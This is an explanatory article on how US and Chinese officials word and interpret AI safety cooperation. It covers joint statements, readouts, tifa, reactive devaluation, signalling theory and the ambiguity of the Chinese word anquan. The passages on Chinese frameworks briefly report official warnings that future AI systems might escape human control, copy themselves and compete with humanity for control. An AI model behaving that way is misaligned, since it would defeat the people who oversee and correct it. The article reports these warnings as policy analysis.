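# How rival governments hear the diplomatic language of AI safety cooperation

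## How governments put an understanding about AI into words

The diplomatic language of AI safety cooperation is the vocabulary governments use to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with one another. It includes terms such as "safety", "guardrails", "human control" and "governance". Officials use these terms in summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and talks between individual states, above all between the United States and China, which lead AI development and compete over it. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a new one in 2026. In both rounds, the two governments often used the same word for different things, and at times one saw a threat in what the other presented as cooperation.

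Anyone following these exchanges has to rely on the several kinds of text that governments publish. A sentence that two delegations negotiated deserves more weight than the same sentence in a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.

### The documents

A joint statement commits both governments to the same words. Negotiators go through it line by line, and neither side can easily disown a phrase afterwards, which is one reason such statements are hard to get. They are rare between the United States and China. When trade negotiators produced one in Geneva in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) presented it as the first joint statement on trade with China in many years. Where the parties disagree on substance, drafters tend to use constructive ambiguity, which is deliberately vague wording that each side can accept on its own reading.

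Governments have less need for that vagueness when each records the shared understanding in its own document and its own words. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, with the next exchange "by November 2026". A day later, the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages together. They match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology, the order of the countries and one preposition, which suggests that the delegations had settled the substance in advance and agreed that each would use its own name for the technology.

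The same two texts differ more in their clauses on Iran. In the American version, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. In the Chinese version, reported in state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), they agreed that Tehran should fulfil its commitment not to develop one. Only the American wording is a prohibition, since the Chinese wording refers to Iran's own promise. Either government can quote its text at home, and to the Iranians, without openly contradicting the other.

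A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting, written separately from the other side's. The two can differ so much that they seem to describe different meetings. *Trump meets Xi*, an issue of the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, sets out both readouts from the leaders' first session in Beijing on 14 May 2026. In the long Chinese readout, Xi announced that he and Trump had agreed to build "a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", a phrase meant to guide relations for three years and beyond. The much shorter White House readout covered market access, fentanyl, farm purchases and the Strait of Hormuz, and did not contain the phrase.

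Three days later the White House adopted the Chinese phrase in a fact sheet, a list of results written chiefly for Americans. The tone of these fact sheets reflects that audience. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), for example, calls the autumn 2025 deal "a massive victory". The May 2026 fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), mostly covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and minerals. It accepts the relationship of strategic stability but adds the conditions "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which do not appear in the Chinese readout of Xi's announcement. By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness and reciprocity".

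The May fact sheet does not mention AI, although the two leaders did discuss it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in reply to a reporter's question that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that Guo was confirming what the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said. The two men gave the talks different purposes. Bessent, in television remarks quoted by Sinocism, spoke of a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the good of humanity.

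A spokesperson's answer is the lightest of these forms. It lets a government put a position on record without raising the matter itself, and it suits occasions when the government wants to say very little. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after Trump claimed Xi liked the name "super intelligence", an unnamed Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the ministry "respects the US side's wording". The reply neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

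Matching sentences in two governments' parallel texts are good evidence that they agreed on something. A phrase in only one side's readout is good evidence only of what that side wanted, and an omission proves little until the later documents are published.

### Why Chinese officials hold on to exact phrases

Chinese political documents are full of official set phrases, called *tifa* (提法), that foreign readers tend to skip. Changes in these phrases signal changes of policy. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes how party leaders argue over a phrase in internal channels until they reach at least an ostensible consensus. They then publish it through the propaganda system as an instruction to the officials who must carry out the policy. Those officials show loyalty by repeating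 it verbatim, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). If the repetition falters, outside analysts may suspect a dispute within the party.

According to Wang, an analyst can recognise a *tifa* because it expresses a political assessment, comes from an identifiable leader or party institution, and appears in documents sent to party bodies. It often also combines two competing aims that officials must pursue together, as in "integrated approach to development and security", a phrase that also matters for Chinese AI policy. Party leaders hold that a *tifa* is scientifically accurate and that rewording it therefore changes the assessment behind it.

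The attitude dates back at least to 1963, when Mao Zedong said that one correct formulation would make the whole nation flourish and one incorrect one would make it decline. *Speaking in Formulae Fitting the Traditional Culture* (2020) takes the remark from the sinologist Michael Schoenhals. Qian Gang, who directed the China Media Project at Hong Kong University, wrote in the project's *Watchwords* (2012) that party phrases are "always used deliberately, never profligately".

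The history of "constructive strategic stability" fits this account. Xi introduced the phrase in May 2026 with an official four-part explanation. It replaced "win-win cooperation", which Semafor recalls had drawn eye-rolls in Washington for more than a decade; American executives joked that it meant China would win twice. The new phrase appeared in the Chinese text of September, and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the party-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi used it again in Shenzhen in November. An American negotiator who offers a synonym to get past a difficulty may think of it as drafting, but the Chinese official across the table may have no authority to accept it, because a new phrase would amount to a new policy.

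Analysts can read too much into official wording. China Media Project itself has warned against "myopia and over-sensitivity" in close readings, after foreign media drew conclusions about Taiwan policy from small changes of tone in a speech by the senior party leader Wang Huning. The RAND study similarly criticizes analysts who infer a political shift from how often a word occurs in one speech. A single odd phrase is weak evidence, particularly in an English translation, and much weaker than a phrase that leaders introduce formally and officials then repeat for months.

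### How American wording changes

American diplomatic wording depends far more on who is president. Under Barack Obama, the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) recorded an agreement to "constructively manage our differences". Under Donald Trump, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017) opened with his wish for a relationship that was "fair and reciprocal". Biden's officials preferred to speak of managing competition responsibly. After Trump returned to office, the White House used his earlier phrase again in the title of *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

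A US president can also change a term overnight because he dislikes it, without any process like the one behind a *tifa*. The Korea Times reports that Trump announced all US documents would say "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound "fake". Chinese officials used to *tifa* may look for a strategy behind an American word that only reflects the president's taste, and Americans used to short-lived slogans may dismiss a binding Chinese formula as padding.

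### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. In Track 1.5 talks, officials, often in a private capacity, meet with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Officials can also discuss AI in meetings on other subjects. Shortly before the Washington summit, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

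The best-known Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security has brought together the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes regular, deliberately discreet meetings in neutral countries, meant in part to give the two governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published a "Consensus Agreement" by another unofficial group, which discusses the digital economy. Its recommendations cover subjects that include semiconductors and AI. Experts can sign a joint text on such matters more easily than governments can, because it binds nobody.

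Scholars sometimes repeat official language, though. In June, Tsinghua CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its introduction contained, with small differences in the English, the sentence that Guo had given to reporters on 19 May about two major AI powers working together for the progress of human civilisation. The sentence stated the government's position, but an American reader might have taken it for the view of independent scholars.

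### Export controls and "containment"

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In the dispute over AI, they mainly cover advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run the strongest models, and the machines that make those chips. Typically, a government requires a licence to export a listed item and can refuse to grant one. American officials defend the controls as a way to keep sensitive technology from the Chinese military. Beijing calls them containment (遏制, *ezhi*), a word that recalls the American strategy of holding back Soviet power during the Cold War. In using it, Beijing denies that the restrictions answer a particular danger and accuses Washington of trying to stop China's rise. China also uses export controls, notably on rare earths, and in the autumn of 2025 the White House counted Beijing's promise to lift some of them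 among its successes. Talks on AI risk have gone ahead with the restrictions in place. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported objections from two Chinese ministries alongside Xi's call for cooperation on AI risks.

### How one phrase comes to have two meanings

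The misunderstandings in the record have three main sources.

- A word has no exact equivalent in the other language. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and what seems to be a single remark by Xi in Shenzhen came out as "safety risks" in Global Times and as "security risks" in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- The listener associates the word with a policy that he resents. Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for talks on AI risk to fear of losing the AI race, and expected tighter controls on China to follow.
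- The word implies an order of states that the listener rejects. Chinese diplomats present "global governance" of AI as a task for all countries, whereas Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any globalist regulation of the technology, in the account of Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

A glossary or a better translation can help where an equivalent term is missing, but it will do little for a listener who resents the policy behind a word, or who understands the word and objects to what it implies. Some disputes are hardly about words. Early in 2024, before the first official talks, analysts told Axios for *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* that the United States and China could not agree on which problems they were trying to solve. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for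 International Peace thought it likely that neither side fundamentally understood the standards and testing systems the other was building.

### The main official encounters

- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: the United States and China sign a declaration on AI risks with 26 other countries and the European Union.
- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi endorse an official dialogue on AI.
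- 14 May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 14–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agree on the terms of the dialogue and on a channel for AI incidents.
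- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi, at their third meeting of the year, discuss human control of AI.

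## How the identity of the speaker changes what a proposal is heard to say

Officials in Washington and Beijing can describe the same AI risk in nearly the same terms and still distrust each other's proposals for dealing with it. Listeners judge a proposal partly by what they believe about the person making it, and they use that belief to interpret whatever the words leave open. Most of the research on this concerns nuclear weapons, trade and territorial disputes, so applying it to AI partly relies on inference.

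### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known analysis of the security dilemma in the 1970s. In this dilemma, a government that fears an attack strengthens its forces purely for protection. Its neighbour can see the forces but not the motive. Because the same forces could also be used to attack, the neighbour arms too. The first government knows it meant no harm, assumes the neighbour knows this as well, and takes the response as proof of hostility. Both end up less secure, although neither wanted a conflict.

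Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. For example, a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder.

Proposals can alarm a rival in the same way weapons do. If the country with the strongest AI models suggests that everyone stop building stronger ones, it may be worried about safety, but the freeze would also preserve its lead. The country in second place can easily work out how the freeze would affect its own position, but it cannot observe whether the leader is really worried.

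Foreign governments also hear what politicians say to voters and colleagues. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that America should beat China by out-innovating it rather than by burdening developers with European-style rules. Cruz was arguing against regulation at home, but a Chinese official could reasonably take the remark as a statement of American aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such talk could push China into a race even if China is not racing now.

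There is some experimental evidence that ordinary people reason this way. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. Both publics reacted in ways consistent with the security dilemma, and the pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents.

Asking each side to imagine the other's point of view is an obvious remedy, but it can backfire. Jackson, in *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, wants American policymakers to ask how far China's unwelcome moves are responses to their own. In experiments, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation. A person who sincerely imagines the rival's position may conclude that the rival has good reason to be dangerous.

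Quek and Bell (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, tested other remedies on the two publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive measures, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. A monograph by Abbe (2026) on how the two nations perceive each other suggests why empathy is unreliable here. American observers tend to project their own outlook onto the Chinese, and Chinese observers tend to assume the relationship is adversarial. Abbe still considers perspective-taking necessary for anticipating Chinese decisions, but not sufficient.

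### Reactive devaluation

The security dilemma arises even between careful observers, because intentions are hard to see. Reactive devaluation is the claim that individuals rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger developed the idea at Stanford University, and Ross's *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) gives the standard account.

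In the best-known study, from 1986, researchers described a nuclear disarmament plan to members of the American public and varied only its named author. The plan began with a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons and ended with their abolition. When respondents believed that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent when the plan was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

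The plan closely resembled one that Gorbachev had announced that January. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he saw it as a way to restart stalled talks and thought Reagan would find it acceptable. Many respondents therefore seem to have suspected a trick in an offer that Gorbachev meant seriously.

A sceptic can reply that the respondents were being sensible. Few of them could calculate what a 50 per cent cut would do to the balance of forces, so they could reasonably infer that a plan Moscow liked probably served Moscow. Another of the Stanford studies is harder to explain this way. Students who wanted the university to sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa compared two compromise plans, and tended to regard whichever one the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. They may have learned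 something about the university's preferences from its choice, but that choice did not change what either plan would do.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, moved the question to a live conflict in three studies:

- Israeli Jews read an actual peace plan written by the Israeli side. They rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government.
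- Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both marked down a Palestinian plan when they believed that it came from the other side. In addition, Jewish "hawks" thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary. Arab respondents likewise saw it as bad for their people and good for the other side. Jewish "doves" did not show this pattern.
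- The last study examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on its author, and whether this helps to explain the lower rating.

The reaction of the Jewish hawks shows that people can also distrust a speaker from their own country. A US president who offers Beijing an AI agreement has to persuade Americans who may distrust him as much as they distrust Xi.

Differences in interpretation matter most in diplomatic drafting. If governments give an ambiguous term its worst meaning whenever a rival proposes it, constructive ambiguity is risky because each side can read a threat into the other's draft while they are still negotiating.

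Governments decide in groups, but this may not protect them from reactive devaluation, the tendency to value a proposal less because a rival made it. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this bias and two related ones in three large experiments and found groups just as susceptible as individuals. Putting a leader in charge made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as susceptible as homogeneous ones.

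Few of these participants were officials. The best reason to think the results also apply to officials is a review by Kertzer (2022), *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, which compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and to the public. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. It is therefore reasonable to expect some devaluation among negotiators, but not to use the 46-point gap of 1986 as an estimate of its size.

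### What studies of AI attitudes leave open

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that presents the same AI safety proposal under an American name and a Chinese name, whether to the public or to officials, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown. There is also little evidence on whether Americans or Chinese respond better to talk of a race, a shared risk or a treaty.

The available surveys measure related attitudes, but not how a proposal's source affects support for it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, respondents used seven-point scales to indicate whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, whether it needs regulation, and whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Someone can see AI as a risk, strongly support both regulation and cooperation, and still reject a particular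 agreement after learning that Beijing or Washington drafted it.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency and system reliability. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* and found that experts in both countries worry about systems escaping human control. The two sides therefore describe much of the risk in similar ways, but neither study examined what happens when one government presents that shared description to the other as a proposal.

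### The objection that interests explain everything

Many scholars of international relations would say that this attention to wording is misplaced. They would call diplomatic language "cheap talk", meaning messages that bind nobody and that a government loses nothing by sending. In their view, governments act on their interests, so if Beijing rejects an American proposal on AI safety, the simplest explanation is that the proposal would leave China worse off.

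Some historical evidence supports this. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) examines American arms control policy under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Both administrations spoke of "strategic stability", but they adapted the idea to support a nuclear balance that favoured the United States. A Soviet negotiator would have had good reason to distrust the phrase.

The same may be true of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials. By their account, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but their priority in every decision was keeping China from getting ahead in AI. This is one second-hand account, and a government can want both safety and a lead. But if the account is accurate, Chinese listeners who suspected a competitive motive were right.

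The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a message can convey when the sender faces no direct penalty for lying. In an AI version of their model, government A knows how dangerous a new kind of system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while government B considers every level equally likely. A sends a message, and B then decides how far to restrain its own developers. B wants the restraint to match the danger, but A wants it to exceed the danger by some amount *b*, because A benefits from a restrained rival. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome.

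If the conflict of interest, *b*, is zero, A can report the exact danger and B can believe it. If *b* is 0.1, B can't rely on exact reports, because A would always exaggerate a little and B would expect it. A can still usefully say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. B then chooses a level of restraint at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A would like restraint of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 A does better by saying "low" and above it by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. The dividing point is ½ − 2*b*, so it falls as the conflict of interest grows and reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. At that value and above, B can learn nothing from what A says.

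This gives a purely rational reason why the same sentence can reassure a listener when one speaker says it and alarm them when another does. A Chinese official may assign a small *b* to a Chinese scientist who warns about a dangerous system and a large *b* to the US Commerce Department. By the same reasoning, cheap talk should work well between two governments that both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, because they have little reason to mislead each other about which telephone number to call.

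Where interests conflict more sharply, a government can try to make its words credible by accepting a loss, or the risk of one. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that a message is credible if a government that did not mean it would have been unwilling to send it. He distinguished sunk costs, which a government bears immediately whatever happens later (for example, by moving troops), from tied hands, which harm it only if it goes back on its word. Fearon wrote mainly about threats, but the same logic applies to reassurance. Admitting foreign inspectors to an AI laboratory would harm a government with something to hide more than one without. Export controls are also a costly signal, and in Beijing they tend to outweigh whatever American officials say about cooperation.

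Costly signals are less reliable than the theory suggests. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three controlled experiments in which some participants could pay to show their determination. Determined participants paid more often, but the receivers did not give way as the senders expected. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) surveyed members of Israel's parliament. Both kinds of costly signal named in the title affected the members' judgments, but how credible members found them depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their political or military experience. In the group experiments in *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived.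 Listeners therefore interpret even costly signals in light of their prior view of the speaker.

### Agreements that leaders have to defend at home

The objection is mostly right, since wording cannot create a common interest where none exists. But two governments may both want an agreement and still be unable to sign a particular text because it would make one of them look as if it had surrendered. The audience that matters in these cases is often domestic.

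*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) reports a 2015 survey experiment in which respondents in China judged a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline for making concessions when the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development, invoked the country's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline when he backed down under American military threats. A Chinese leader may therefore find a limit on AI much easier to accept if he can present it as a Chinese or United Nations initiative than if it comes as an American demand.

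*Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo, 2024) found that, during the trade war, the Chinese government could reduce the political damage of backing down by describing it as a "win". When America used the same description, it could undermine Beijing's effort, even if America was the one backing down. The White House's habit of announcing victories over China may therefore make a deal harder for Beijing to keep, even if it helps sell the deal to Americans.

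The speaker's reputation also affects how voters at home judge a proposal. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that voters trust conciliatory moves more readily from hawkish leaders than from dovish ones, whether or not the diplomacy succeeds. Trump may therefore have had more freedom than Biden to endorse a Chinese phrase such as "constructive strategic stability", although nobody has tested that case.

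Leaders can also misjudge what their own public will accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Something similar may happen among experts. Michael Cerny, who co-wrote a study of the American debate on China, told The Wire China that confrontational language may make people's views seem more confrontational than they are. A negotiator might then reject a workable phrase because they overestimate how many people would object to it.

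Public wording can still tie a government's hands, in Fearon's terms. Once a president has defended a formula on television, or Xi has introduced a new *tifa* that officials must repeat, dropping it is embarrassing.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions, and researchers could test some of them fairly cheaply. They could show American and Chinese respondents, and ideally retired negotiators, the same AI proposal attributed to Washington, Beijing or the United Nations. Some respondents would also be told clearly what each country would gain and lose and how inspectors would check compliance. If the author's name stopped mattering once people had that information, they had been using it as a clue to interests. If their responses still differed widely depending on the named author, they were reacting to the name itself.

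Negotiating records would be stronger evidence because they show what officials did when the stakes were real. The most useful cases are those where the wording or sponsor changed but the obligations did not. If a government refused a text and then accepted it after such a change, that would support the view that wording or sponsorship matters. If refusals ended only when one side eased a restriction or offered something of value, interests would be the better explanation. The September 2026 agreement could be a test because each government used its own name for the dialogue, but the published texts do not show whether either would have rejected the agreement over a single shared name. Finding out would require the drafts or testimony from the negotiators.

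## "Safety" and "security": one Chinese word and two English ones

When a Chinese official proposes cooperation on AI *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security", an English-speaking listener has to work out what the proposal is about before asking whom it would benefit. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, while security means protection from people who intend harm. A seat belt is a safety device and a lock is a security device. Chinese speakers understand the difference perfectly well, but they rely on context or on a compound to express it:

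- *guojia anquan* (国家安全) is national security. Xi's official doctrine on the subject, which dates from 2014, treats the security of the political system as its foundation.
- *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is cybersecurity.
- *anquan shengchan* (安全生产) is production safety, the prevention of accidents in mines, factories and other workplaces.
- *shipin anquan* (食品安全) is food safety.

"AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) could be an extension of any of these. An engineer may think of a system that fails, while an internet regulator may think of a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. Chinese AI rules cover both.

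### What Chinese rules put under the word

The most detailed rules for chatbots and similar services are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This national standard took effect in November 2025 and applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The first group is eight violations of "socialist core values", which start with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system and include harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The other groups are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven infringements of other people's rights (such as privacy), and two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer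 in sensitive services such as medical information.

The standard requires developers to test with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Developers also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and the second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject altogether.

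Alex Colville of China Media Project used this standard to challenge the belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. He examined a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by a key body that helped draft it. The questions treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. The project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's named some but added official talking points. The standard is much stronger evidence than these few prompts, which are weak evidence of how the models behave in general, because anyone can read which risks it puts first.

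None of the 31 items mentions weapons of mass destruction or AI that escapes human control. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to Western AI safety institutes, earlier technical guidance from February 2024 did encourage companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement by AI systems. The guidance included no tests for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard left them out.

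The severe risks appeared again that September in the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), guidance written by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might try to seize control from humans. Its classification of "safety risks" also included "cognitive warfare", threats to "ideological security" and the export restrictions that "certain countries" use to disrupt the supply of chips. American readers would recognise the weapons and the loss of control as AI safety, but they might be surprised to find US trade policy there too, especially since Beijing accuses Washington of overstretching national security (泛安全化).

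TC260 revised the framework in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the revision covers catastrophic risks more fully and proposes keeping weapons-related data out of training and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the revised text's warning that AI's intelligence could suddenly "leap", after which a system might copy itself and compete with humanity for control. *Anquan* covers national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told readers of the internet regulator's website that the framework protects all three.

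The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer note that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain prominent. They also think Chinese regulators can turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 produced a draft plan for the standards four months after the first framework. Severe risks therefore have a real place in Chinese policy documents, but a company launching a chatbot faces much more specific demands about politics than about biological weapons.

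### How translators choose

Translators have no settled rule for *anquan*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, explains in a note that it chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese drafters chose "security" for their own English title, which begins "Basic security requirements". Neither word fits the political risks very well. A chatbot that criticises the Party at a user's request is neither an accident in the ordinary sense nor a case of sabotage. CSET described an earlier draft of the standard as primarily an effort to stop AI from generating content that the Party finds objectionable.

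CSET could not use one English word throughout, either. Its translation uses "model safety" but "security audits". It calls a companion standard "Security Specifications", although CSET had translated a draft on the same subject as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Someone who searched in English only for "AI safety" could miss half of a set of Chinese rules whose titles all use the same word.

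Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear. This is honest, but a slash would look odd in a joint statement. In December 2024, a group of Chinese AI companies published a pledge on AI *anquan* in Chinese and English, and the English version uses "AI safety and security". That phrase covers the whole Chinese term, but it commits the signatories to two subjects in English instead of one.

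The Party's translators had to choose between "safety" and "security" in July 2024, after the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior leaders that sets economic and social policy for several years. Their English text calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". As Sheehan notes, the clause comes in a passage on public security governance, after items on food and drug safety, "biosafety and biosecurity" and cybersecurity. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in each of these items, but the translators rendered it variously as "safety", "security" and, for biology, both.

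The switching between "safety" and "security" in the English versions of Chinese AI documents more likely reflects different offices writing for different readers than changes in policy. TC260's own English title for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the guidance that preceded the national standard, used "security". Five months later, the committee put "Safety" in the title of its September framework, for which it supplied the English text itself. The national standard went back to "security" in 2025. If the English wording were a signal, Chinese policy would have reversed itself twice in about a year. The framework presents itself as an effort to build consensus among governments and international organisations, which already used the phrase "AI safety", while the standard is for Chinese companies and belongs to a series on cybersecurity.

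The clause's position in the plenum document is better evidence of what the leaders meant. The document deals with AI-generated content in another section, so Sheehan argues that they had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He contrasts this with an older slogan about making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which seemed from its context to be about national security and sovereign control. Official commentary on the plenum was mixed, however. An explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, while a People's Daily article called for research into "frontier safety technology". A later high-level document, discussed in *AI Safety in China #20*, was more specific and mentioned early warning and emergency response systems.

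Chinese specialists also distinguish AI *anquan* from cybersecurity and data security. In a January report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a government think tank, argued that AI *anquan* involves more complex sources of risk than either and is harder to test. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) translates a white paper that CAICT published on the subject in 2018. The translation uses "security" throughout the title and headings, but the paper begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, a classic subject of what English speakers now call AI safety.

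### Why China's institute is also for development

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. When the institutes' international network first met in San Francisco a year later, China had no equivalent and was not a member. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA.

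The Chinese name of China's AI safety institute (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety, while its English name puts safety first. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates the Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

The pairing follows the *tifa* that calls for an "integrated approach to development and security". An institute for *anquan* alone would have sounded as though it had only half of the official task. Sheehan quotes a related saying among Chinese policy advisers, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. By that reasoning, development is a form of *anquan*, because a country that falls behind in AI becomes vulnerable. The word "development" is close to obligatory in the name, so an American who takes it as proof that the safety work is a cover is probably reading too much into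 it.

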